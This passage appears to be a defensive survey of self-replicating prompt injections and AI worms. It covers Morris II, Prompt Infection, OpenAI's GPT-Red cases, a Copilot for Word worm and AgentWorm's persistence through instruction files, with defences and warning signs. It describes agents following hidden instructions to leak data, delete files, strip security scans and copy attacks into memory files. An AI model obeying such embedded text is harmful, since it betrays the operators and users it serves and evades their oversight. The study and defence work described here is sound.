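# Malicious text and code passed between AI systems: recognising infection, vetting what arrives and judging the sender

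## How one AI system can compromise another

AI systems now exchange messages, files and code, often without a person reading them. Through these exchanges, one system can make another act against the people who run it. The receiving system reads a document with an instruction buried in it and carries the instruction out. Sometimes it also copies the instruction into its own messages and documents, which further systems then read. Researchers have demonstrated such chains since 2024 and describe them in terms borrowed from computer viruses and worms. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to find ideas that spread among AI systems working together, and judged the risk real but currently limited.

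### Agents and what they read

An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act (send messages, edit files, run code) as well as answer. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real-world systems.

The model inside an agent produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It works from its context, which is all the text it reads before the next output. This includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions, and anything the tools have brought back, such as an email or a web page. The model receives all of this as one continuous stream. Developers mark off the parts with role tags such as "system", "user" and "tool", and train models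 to give some roles more authority than others. The model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

A company might buy components through an AI purchasing agent. The agent can read anything a supplier sends, as well as the company's stock levels, order history, the prices it pays other suppliers and the most it will pay for each part. At the start of each session, the agent reads a file of standing instructions and a memory file of its own notes. It can write to both files, draft purchase orders, add to a shared folder that the company's finance and warehouse agents read, and run scripts on the machine where it works. It can also message suppliers' agents and the company's other agents, and place orders below a fixed sum without approval.

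An unknown supplier's agent gets in touch. This counterpart (the AI system on the other side of an exchange, usually run by someone else) sends a message with an offer, along with a price list and a connector script that would pull the supplier's current prices into the company's ordering system. Some weeks later it sends a small model for predicting delivery times. The supplier may be a fraud or an honest firm whose agent someone else has compromised, and the four items could look the same in either case.

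*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites three conditions under which an attacker can steal data through an agent: the agent takes in untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The purchasing agent meets all three conditions and could hardly do its job otherwise.

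### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Older software had a similar weakness. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL, and attackers learned to type fragments of SQL into web forms, so that the database executed what should have been a customer's name. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the customer's text, so the database cannot read that text as a command.

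David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never get a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection, because a model doesn't handle data and instructions separately. It only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. The request and the hidden line reach the model in the same form. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no grammar that would allow this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

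Role tags are meant to tell a model who is speaking, but the models tested in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) relied largely on style, which an attacker can choose. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When given text that sounded like a user but carried the tool tag, it assigned the true label a probability of only about 9% to 20% and mostly attributed the text to the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of trials that met the study's definition of success) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

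Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that the problem has no complete solution inside a model that handles trusted and untrusted text in one shared pipeline. Suppose an ideal observer sees the model's internal representation of some text and must guess which side it came from, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

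$$P_e^{\star} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\Big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when both kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9 the observer still errs one time in twenty. The proof adds two further steps. Untrusted text feeds into the same sums from which the model computes its decisions to refuse a request or call a tool, and no finite amount of training covers the endless ways of re-encoding the same content. Nothing inside such a pipeline can therefore guarantee that those decisions stay the same when an attacker merely puts a request into another form.

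How much this proves depends on the overlap. Single tokens overlap trivially, because the word "the" has the same numerical code in a command as in an invoice. For the context-dependent representations that steer a model, Pant and colleagues assume overlap rather than prove it, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues are better evidence. The property is also modest, since a model that obeyed every injection in every encoding would satisfy it. And a theorem about perfect prevention does not establish how often prevention fails in practice. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, most models followed an ordinary injected command in 0–2% of trials, while the rate for text that imitated a more trusted role was 56–70%.

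The theorem does not apply to some designs. Pant and colleagues list separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally keeps untrusted text out of control decisions, and an external program that decides which tool calls to allow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argues that the separation has to come from outside the model. That seems right for today's models, although separate encoders would be a change to the model itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such redesigns as open research, and describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but short of a hard boundary. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that a stranger can persuade it to use, and planning for the worst the stranger could do with them.

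### Compromise and infection

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction, against its operator's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two everyday examples. Text in an apartment listing gets an assistant to recommend that apartment regardless of what the user asked for, and an email gets an assistant with inbox access to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. Brodt and colleagues call this indirect injection, because the attacker only plants text for the system to find. They call it direct injection when the attacker is the chatbot's user.

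An agent that acts on an attacker's instructions is compromised. It is infected if the content it received both compromised it and makes it pass that content, or its effect, to others. Both of OpenAI's cases are compromises but not infections.

An AI assistant can adopt an attacker's goal without being able to spread it, so some studies measure the two separately. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 groups of people whose personal assistants had private memories and no contact with one another except through the documents their users exchanged. The experimenters poisoned one document in each group and counted two outcomes. In "goal infection", an assistant's memory preserved the attacker's goal. In "full infection", it also preserved enough of the spreading mechanism to continue the chain. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants acquired the goal and 71% the full infection; with GPT-5.6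 Luna, the figures were 38% and 32%. Assistants often kept the goal but reworded the instruction for spreading it until it no longer worked. Papadopoulos and colleagues define an infected agent as one that goes on to infect others, but they score infection by whether the agent's memory file clearly advocates the planted idea, which is closer to goal infection. Comparing infection rates across papers therefore requires checking what each one counted.

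A self-replicating prompt is a prompt injection that includes an instruction to reproduce itself in the model's output. Researchers borrow the name of the Morris worm, as with the 2024 email attack Morris II, because a self-replicating prompt also spreads from system to system without further help from its author. The Morris worm was a self-replicating program that the graduate student Robert Morris released in November 1988. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, it hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within hours, severely slowing them but not destroying files. The press also uses "AI worm" for a program that runs on a language model and breaks into ordinary computers, like the one in Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). The victims of such a program need not be AI systems.

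### The five stages of an infection

An infection has five stages: entry, adoption, persistence, payload and transmission. The table follows a poisoned price list through each stage in the purchasing agent and gives the nearest step in Brodt and colleagues' scheme.

| Stage | What happens | In the purchasing example | Nearest kill-chain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker's text reaches the agent's context | The agent opens the price list | Initial access |
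| Adoption | The model treats the text as an instruction | The agent starts to follow a hidden line in the list | Privilege escalation, if the model would normally refuse |
| Persistence | The instruction outlives the session | The agent copies the line into its memory file | Persistence |
| Payload | The attack does something beyond spreading | The agent tells the supplier the most the company will pay | Actions on objective |
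| Transmission | The agent passes on the instruction or its effect | The agent's summary in the shared folder contains the line, and the finance agent reads it | Lateral movement |

An agent that deals with strangers should expect to receive hostile text sooner or later, but receiving it does no harm by itself. Adoption depends on how the model responds, and another agent, unlike a static document such as a price list, can keep pressing for the response it wants. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, the infected agent kept up a conversation with its target for several turns. When the target hesitated or asked a question, the infected agent offered more justification and made stronger claims of authority.

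*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) divides persistence into a "carrier write", when the agent stores the attacker's text or a paraphrase of it, and "re-entry", when a later read brings the stored text back into the context. At re-entry the text is harder for a defender to spot, because it comes from the agent's own files and no longer looks like outside input. Brodt and colleagues also distinguish cases by how reliably the text returns. An instruction in an old email stays dormant until a search happens to retrieve that email, whereas one in long-term memory enters every later session.

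Not every infection goes through all five stages. The incident table of Brodt and colleagues includes a 2024 demonstration called Prompt Infection, which passed from agent to agent with no persistence. Payloads also vary in severity, and even a harmless one can distract agents from their work. Papadopoulos and colleagues spread a love of whales, among other ideas, and a team of coding agents assigned a programming job spent its time discussing whales and set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project".

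A hop is one transmission from an infected system to a new one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counts hops from the planted document, so its hop 1 is the document infecting the first assistant, and its hop 2 is the first time one assistant infects another.

A kill chain lists, in order, what an attack has to accomplish, so that defenders can find good places to stop it. Brodt and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, wrote one for "promptware", their word for prompts that behave like malware. It has seven steps, two more than the table shows. In reconnaissance, the injected prompt gets the model to reveal which files, tools and other agents are within reach. An attacker who already knows the target can skip this step. Command and control is a channel through which the attacker keeps sending new orders. It requires persistence and an agent that fetches text from the internet, and many attacks don't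 use it. Lateral movement is also broader than transmission, because it includes an assistant misusing its permissions to open another application on the same device without copying anything.

Schneier and his co-authors applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 of these covered four or more steps, according to the paper's abstract and incident table, though its introduction says at least fifteen. Attacks from 2023 covered two or three steps, and the first to cover five came in March 2024. Part of that growth probably occurred because the products were gaining memory and tools over the same years. Most of the attacks compromised a system and went no further. The table records lateral movement in only eleven of the 36 cases, four of them through misuse of permissions. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Schneier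 and his co-authors recommend that defenders assume entry will occur and concentrate on the steps after it.

### What can carry an infection

Almost anything an agent takes in can be a carrier. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model whose job is to attack other models, it built scenarios in which the attacker might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. Across the research as a whole, the carriers are these:

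- Messages, such as emails, chat posts and direct messages between agents. They need no file, and their sender can reply.
- Documents, which include price lists, reports, web pages, calendar invitations, support tickets and images. The security researcher Håkon Måløy showed that Microsoft's Copilot for Word would follow tiny white-on-white text in a source document and copy it into the new file, which then became a carrier itself. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and two attempts at a fix failed, as Joos (2026) reported in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*.
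- Memory and instruction files. The agent often writes the attacker's text into these itself, after reading it somewhere else, and an instruction file carries special weight because the software loads it into the agent's standing instructions at every start.
- Skills and code. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. The incidents that Brodt and colleagues collected include a skill file that led Anthropic's Claude Cowork to give away a user's files, and an attack called AgentHopper that spread among coding assistants through code repositories.
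- Model files, which can contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Some file formats also let a model file run code when a program loads it.
- Training data, through which an attacker can shape a model that the victim trains.

NIST distinguishes the risk of models encountering adversarial data, as in indirect prompt injection, from the risk of using insecure models, such as those trained on poisoned data. The purchasing example involves both, as well as the risk from ordinary malicious code. The supplier's message and price list can do harm only if the purchasing agent's model accepts what they contain. The connector script can do harm without that once the agent has started it, because the computer executes whatever is in the file. The forecasting model could predict delivery times accurately for months, then give false predictions whenever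 a particular part number appears, and the agent would have no suspicious text to read. If the company trains its own forecasting model on delivery records from the supplier, those records become a carrier too.

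## Recognising instructions that copy themselves through messages and documents

A self-replicating prompt spreads when one system's output becomes another system's input. The attacker has to deliver only the first copy. A model reads the prompt and repeats it in a reply, a summary or a new document, and ordinary software carries that text to the next model.

### How an output becomes the next input

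*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes the kind of application at risk as one that accepts messages from outside, stores them automatically, draws on them when it writes, and exchanges messages with copies of itself on other people's machines. Commercial email assistants fit this description, and they have each of these features because users want it.

Email assistants usually store and retrieve emails through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software converts each saved email into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what the email is about. When the user asks for a draft, the software finds the emails whose embeddings are closest to that of the request and adds them to the model's context. A hostile email that arrived in March can therefore re-enter the context in June if the user asks for a draft on the same subject.

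Reports often call such attacks "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the term means only that nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. The application must still index, retrieve and process the hostile text automatically, and an operator can switch off any of those steps.

Sending can be automatic too. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) distinguishes assistants that draft a message for the user's approval from "fully agentic" ones that send it without asking. A user who reviews the draft may notice a strange passage at the bottom, but only if the text is visible and they read that far.

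In an earlier version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues called spread through storage passive, because the infected email stays there until a later message causes it to be retrieved. They called spread active when the application chooses its next action from the model's output, so a crafted email can make the assistant forward a copy at once. Active spread should show up as a burst of unexpected outgoing mail. Passive spread is harder to trace because weeks may pass between the email's arrival and the first copy.

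The purchasing agent from the earlier example could pass on an infection without sending any email, through its summaries in the shared folder.

### Morris II and the Enron emails

Cohen and colleagues built their worm, Morris II, in 2024 to show that this chain could work. (It appears as "RAGworm" in a later version of *Here Comes the AI Worm*.) Its prompt has three parts: a jailbreak *j*, which is text meant to get the model to obey what follows; an instruction *r* to replicate the input in the output; and an instruction *m* to do something malicious. For a model *G*, the definition is

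$$G(\text{pre}_1 \Vert j \Vert r \Vert m \Vert \text{suf}_1) \rightarrow \text{pre}_2 \Vert j \Vert r \Vert m \Vert p_2 \Vert \text{suf}_2$$

where ‖ joins pieces of text, "pre" and "suf" are harmless text before and after, and *p* is the payload that the model produces, such as a list of private details. The harmless text can change with every email, while *j*, *r* and *m* must come through intact. An attacker can choose from many jailbreaks and many malicious tasks, so a filter that looks for one known wording will miss the others.

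The researchers tested the worm on an email assistant they wrote, mostly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The emails came from the public archive of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers created mailboxes for 20 randomly chosen employees, each with 100 real emails, half sent and half received, plus the infected one.

Whether the software retrieved the infected email depended heavily on the email's harmless opening. When the assistant fetched 70% of the mailbox, an email that opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron was retrieved 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for one that opened with general greetings. An attacker who knows the target organisation therefore has an advantage. When the assistant fetched 60% of the mailbox, retrieval of the Enron version ranged from 19.9% to 57.1% depending on the embedding software.

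With 20 emails in the context, the whole sequence (retrieval, an exact copy and a leak of at least one private item) succeeded in about one in five of the model's replies and expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the model wrote from a subject line alone, because the subject lines didn't mention Enron. The leaked details went to the user's next correspondent. The prompt had no control over the address line, so the attacker received nothing, and the likely harm was embarrassment. Some of the "private" details were made up. In a separate test, 26% of the email addresses the model listed were wrong with 10 emails in the context, and 37% were wrong with 100.

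In a further experiment, the researchers followed the worm from employee to employee for 20 hops, in 50 random orders. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the prompt copied itself and delivered its payload more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails shared the context. With 10 emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to 64% by the last hop. The researchers placed the infected email in the model's context at every hop, so these percentages measure how faithfully a model copies a prompt it has already retrieved, not the chance that the worm reaches 20 people.

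Exact copying also makes the worm easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, that compares each email the model writes with every email it has just read. It uses three standard measures of shared wording and passes the highest score on each to a small classifier. If the classifier flags the overlap as suspicious, the detector warns the user before the email is sent. The check is fast and takes little compute because it needs no extra call to a language model.

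In a test on emails kept out of its training, the detector flagged 1.5% of clean emails when its threshold was chosen to catch every worm in the test. At the default threshold, it flagged 2.8%. Even the lower rate is a burden when worms are rare. If one outgoing email in 10,000 carried a worm, the user would see about 150 false alarms for each worm it caught.

The detector worked well on malicious tasks and jailbreaks it had not seen in training. It did less well on a different mailbox, Hillary Clinton's released emails, where the probability that it scored an infected email above a clean one (the area under the curve, or AUC) ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the measures used. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works, and rewording is the obvious way to evade it. Rewording can also happen without an attacker's help. The assistants in *Share-Borne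 AI Virus* often kept the attacker's goal but paraphrased the instruction to spread it, and a detector that looks for copied wording could easily miss the paraphrase.

### Prompt Infection and chains of agents

Morris II spread between different people's assistants. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied copying inside a single application, where several agents work on a request in turn. Only the first agent reads anything from outside, but malicious instructions can still reach the others because each one reads what the previous agent wrote.

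The infected document in their experiments contained an instruction to abandon the original task, a payload with different jobs for different agents, an instruction to replicate, and a shared note for collecting data. In the data theft test, the document reader passed the prompt to an agent with access to a database. That agent added customer records to the note, and a third agent wrote code to send the records to the attacker. Unlike Morris II, this attack returns the stolen data, because one of the agents has a tool that can contact outside systems.

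In scam and malicious-link attacks, the last agent in the chain delivered the attacker's message to the user but left out the self-copying prompt. A person who checks only the final answer would therefore miss the copies, which are in the messages between agents. Many operators never look at those messages.

Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 120 user requests spread across emails, PDFs and web pages. To isolate the effect of replication, they compared the self-replicating prompt with one that told the first agent to pass on a single order. When every agent could read the whole conversation, replication raised success in the scam, malware and content manipulation tests by about 14% for GPT-4o and 209% for GPT-3.5. In data theft, it helped with three agents but hurt in longer chains, probably because each agent also had to copy a long prompt correctly. When agents saw only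 part of the conversation, the replicating prompt's success was about 20% lower, because the chain broke if one agent failed to copy it. The order without replication rarely got beyond two agents.

GPT-4o was more likely than GPT-3.5 to carry the attack through. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was mostly because the model ignored them (66% of failures, against 9% for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy, did nothing or made some other error. These failures suggest that the precision that makes a model useful also makes it copy an instruction reliably once it has accepted it, which fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect record in the Morris II test.

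The second half of the study simulated a town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 20 in the next smallest after 6.3. The number of infected agents rose steeply, then levelled off as uninfected agents ran out. The experimenters made the spread easier than it would usually be by letting the injection directly override the agents' standing instructions.

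Whether the infection lasted depended on what the agents recalled. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, selected partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a model assigned. GPT-4o gave the infected text an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When the researchers added a line to the infected text telling the scoring model to give full marks, the model obeyed, the score rose to 10, and the infection took over the town.

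Lee and Tiwari also tried a simple defence, labelling every message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced attack success by only 5%. Combined with a special symbol marking text from other agents, it stopped every attack in the test. The symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adjusted their prompt. They wrote all their attacks by hand and expected automatically generated ones to work better.

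The problem has persisted since the 2024 models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system built to resemble a production one. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the architecture reduced that to 4.2%.

### OpenAI's simulated cases

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". GPT-Red, its model for attacking other models, had found such injections in June. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given GPT-Red an extra goal during training, which was to make the injection get the target model to repeat it somewhere others could read it.

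The email case is the most instructive for a defender because it looks harmless. A user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session for Thursday at five. The email contained a hidden note with instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the full message at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system could index it. The assistant did both, so its reply contained the note, where the next assistant could read it. The note didn't mention copying itself, and a person might well make the same request in good faith.

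In another case, a user asked an agent to make a spreadsheet from a set of data. A fake system warning in the data led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a variant with a fake compaction note, an imitation of the summary that an agent's software makes when a conversation grows too long. The note led the agent to remove a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how a program is assembled.

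The Slack case involved more steps. The agent followed a series of messages that seemed relevant to its task, each leading it to the next and a little further from what the user had asked. By the end, it was sending a nonsense word to a recipient the attacker had named and reposting the injection. Reports call this attack "multi-hop", but the hops are messages that one agent read in succession, and no second agent became infected.

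In the email and file cases, the attacking and target models were both derived from GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack case, the target was GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found the attack. All the tools were simulated. As Cross notes, the published examples show one agent reproducing an injection, and OpenAI observed no effect outside the simulation. The results therefore show that recent models can write the copy, but not how often a second agent would act on it. OpenAI has made self-replication one of the goals GPT-Red pursues when it trains against future models, and expects those models to resist it better.

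### Copilot for Word

Håkon Måløy's white-on-white attack on Copilot for Word went further in that it worked in a commercial product. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that the software discards colour and font size before the model reads a document, so text that a person can't see looks the same to the model as any other text.

iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a demonstration in which Copilot halved the financial figures in a report as well as copying the hidden prompt. The user didn't have to attach the poisoned file, since Copilot could find it by itself while searching the user's OneDrive storage for relevant material. Deleting the attacker's file does not end the chain either. Måløy's own account, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the instructions can keep spreading without the original document.

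Måløy told Microsoft on March 6, 2026, and Joos dates the company's confirmation to March 31. What followed shows how hard such a flaw is to close:

- In early April, Microsoft released a new editing mode for Copilot, and the original wording stopped working. A reworded prompt got through.
- On July 14, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5. By the next day Måløy had got past that too, using GPT-5.6.
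- On July 28, after 144 days, he published the mechanism but withheld the exact wording. No complete fix was in place.

Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* acknowledges that Microsoft's changes made the attack harder. Måløy had also not shown that opening or sharing an infected file was enough to trigger it. Someone has to use Copilot to draft or edit a document with the infected file as a source. The attack therefore spreads only through ordinary office work, which slows the spread but also makes it look like normal activity.

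### What has happened on live systems

Reports of "AI worms" often conflate four findings: an injection was present, a model obeyed it, the model wrote a copy, and another system passed the copy on. Only the last demonstrates spread. A count of hostile messages in an inbox or on a social network for agents shows only that injections were present.

An agent's inbox can be full of injections without the agent being compromised, as an informal contest showed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a test agent, built on the agent software OpenClaw, and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people took part, and Willison reports that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against leaking credentials, changing its own files or executing commands from emails. This is encouraging evidence about one well-instructed agent,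 but contestants had to extract the secret to win, so getting the agent to quote an email in full through a harmless-looking request would not have counted.

In December 2025 OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT that the security firm Radware had named ZombieAgent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* explains that ChatGPT, when connected to a user's email, could follow hidden commands in a message it read. Radware said the possible uses included spreading the attack through the inbox, stealing data and planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

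| Case | Where it ran | Furthest step shown |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II | The researchers' own email assistant | Copies over 20 simulated hops, with retrieval assumed |
| Prompt Infection | The researchers' own agent chains and simulated town | Infection of every agent |
| OpenAI's cases | Simulated tools | One agent writes a copy |
| Copilot for Word | Commercial product, in a researcher's demonstration | An infected document infects the next |
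| ZombieAgent | Commercial product, in a security firm's research | Worm-like spread by email, listed among the flaw's uses |
| OpenClaw contest | Live test agent receiving strangers' emails | Injections present, no secret leaked, copying not tested |

None of these is an outbreak. Gridinsoft found no public evidence in Måløy's report that anyone had used the Word attack against a real organisation, and Cohen and colleagues kept Morris II in the laboratory. Brodt and colleagues classed only three of the 36 studies and incidents they collected as AI worms, though two of those three covered five steps of the kill chain, the best coverage of any category. *AgentWorm* and *Mind Viruses* studied infections that persist in an agent's own files.

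### Signs to look for

Any single sign below can have an innocent explanation. Email programs routinely quote earlier messages, so an injection can travel in a quoted thread without any model having obeyed it. The worrying combination is a passage that addresses an AI reader and also contains instructions to copy or preserve that passage.

- **A request to reproduce text in full.** The wording may be "quote", "append", "include verbatim" or "keep this notice", usually with an administrative excuse such as indexing. If a supplier's price list asks that its terms appear in full in every summary, the purchasing agent's operator should read those terms before the agent writes to the shared folder.
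- **Long passages in the output that the task didn't call for.** A two-line confirmation of a delivery date has no reason to contain 200 words from the supplier's email. Comparing outputs with inputs finds exact copies, and it works best on the messages between agents, because the last agent may have removed the evidence.
- **System notices in the wrong place.** A warning, a summary of the conversation or a change of role should come from the agent's own software. In a spreadsheet cell or an email body, it is probably an imitation.
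- **A difference between what a person sees and what the model receives.** Extracting a document's plain text and comparing it with the displayed page exposes white or very small lettering.
- **Different orders for different agents.** A normal business document has no reason to tell a database agent to do one thing and the last agent in a chain another, or to instruct a model on how important a memory is.
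- **A trail of messages that leads away from the task.** Each step in OpenAI's Slack case looked relevant by itself. Comparing the agent's latest action with the user's original request reveals the drift.
- **The same oddity in several places.** Replies that switch to Spanish for no reason, an unfamiliar heading at the end of emails from different colleagues, or figures that change between a source and the report drafted from it may all point to one source. The place to start is the earliest document in which the oddity appears, together with everything that any assistant has since written from it.

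## Recognising infection that persists in memory and instruction files

When a session ends, an agent loses any hostile text it has read, unless it saved some of it. An instruction file is the most damaging place to save it. The agent can edit the file while talking to a stranger, and at the next start the software adds the file's contents to the agent's standing instructions, which the model treats as its operator's orders.

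### From a message to a standing order

Most experiments in this area use or imitate OpenClaw. Its SOUL.md file describes the agent's character and values, and its AGENTS.md file sets out working procedures, including what to do at the start of each session. According to *AgentWorm*, OpenClaw loads both files every time it starts, along with memory files and skill definitions, and never checks who wrote each line. Operators commonly add lines that tell the agent to act without asking permission.

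Suppose the supplier's agent tells the purchasing agent that customers normally add a line to their start-up steps to keep prices current. The purchasing agent has edited AGENTS.md before at its operator's request, so the edit looks routine. By the next morning the supplier's message is no longer in the context, but the line is still in AGENTS.md, with nothing to show that it came from a supplier.

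*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an attack that gets a website to deliver malicious code to its visitors. In the "reflected" form, which resembles an ordinary prompt injection, the code reaches only a visitor whose own request carries it. In the "stored" form, which resembles an injection in an instruction file, the site keeps the code and serves it to every later visitor. Developers let agents edit instruction files so that the agents can remember useful facts, such as that a warehouse closes early on Fridays.

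### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026 under the title *ClawWorm*, tested a worm built around this weakness on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw. An infected agent tried to get an uninfected agent to change its own AGENTS.md in one of three ways: a link to a web page with a set-up template, a recommended skill whose set-up steps made the change, or a direct message containing the text to add. The payload collected details about the host machine, wasted its computing resources or fetched new instructions from the attacker's web address.

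The worm added a start-up step to AGENTS.md, so that the payload ran at every start, and a rule about replying in shared channels, so that ordinary conversation spread the worm. A trial succeeded only if the target stored the text, ran the payload after a restart and then included the worm in its answer to a routine prompt. Success therefore means that the agent was ready to infect others. The researchers ran separate tests of whether the worm spread to other agents.

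The revised paper reports 50 trials for each combination of model, route and payload, or 2,250 in all. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
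| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 stopped most attacks that arrived by web page or direct message, but nine in ten of those delivered as skills succeeded. A skill's set-up steps are supposed to make changes, so a model has less reason to question them. The experimenters' script also included pre-installed skill packages, which may have made this route easier than it would be for an outside attacker. However, Gadgil and colleagues cite a real campaign in which malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace poisoned SOUL.md and memory files.

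An agent that refused once could still be infected later. The infected agent could make three attempts of up to eight turns each, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 the success rate rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after the last. With GLM-5 it rose less, from 48% to 56%.

In 90 further trials, all with the paper's default model, Minimax-M2.5, the text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts every time, and the payload ran again at 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Minimax-M2.5 was the most compliant of the five models, so another model might have removed the text more often.

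The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops each. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, because a package or a page delivers the same text every time. Chains that used direct messages, where each model had to write the text out again, averaged 3.0. Over successive copies, a coordinator's directive turned into a peer's suggestion.

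The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate framework that scans skills for dangerous commands. The scanner blocked the original payloads in every attempt, but after the researchers rewrote them, 57% of trials succeeded, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

### Which defences stopped it

On four of the five models, *AgentWorm* tested written warnings taken from real OpenClaw users. Without a warning, 65% of attacks succeeded. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and adding a rule that outside content is data and never instructions lowered it to 53%. Adding an explicit ban on editing workspace files at the request of messages, web pages or skills lowered it to 37%. This strictest warning failed mostly because the model found the ban and the worm's steps in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the steps, which were more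 specific.

Limiting which shell commands the agent could run stopped the payload from running, so overall success, as the paper defines it, fell to zero. But agents still stored the worm in 75% of trials (79% without the limits) and passed it on in 70% (76% without). OpenClaw writes files through a different function from the one that runs commands, so the limits didn't protect AGENTS.md. An operator who watches only for malicious commands would miss these infected agents, which the researchers call "asymptomatic carriers".

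Sandbox isolation stopped every attack. With it on, OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a disposable container, and any change to AGENTS.md disappears when the session ends. Legitimate changes disappear too, so the operator has to make lasting edits another way. The sandbox also doesn't stop a model from obeying a message during the session, and the 2024 Prompt Infection attack spread between agents without saving anything.

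Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. *AgentWorm* examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. None turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Authentication was required in 51, but it only controls who may contact the agent and does not help against a worm that arrives in a permitted conversation. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and many of the files were templates, but none of the 14 active deployments or 36 backups of real set-ups had either control. Convenience is part of the reason. One operator relaxed the approval settings because they took up 20 to 30 minutes a day.

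### Mind Viruses

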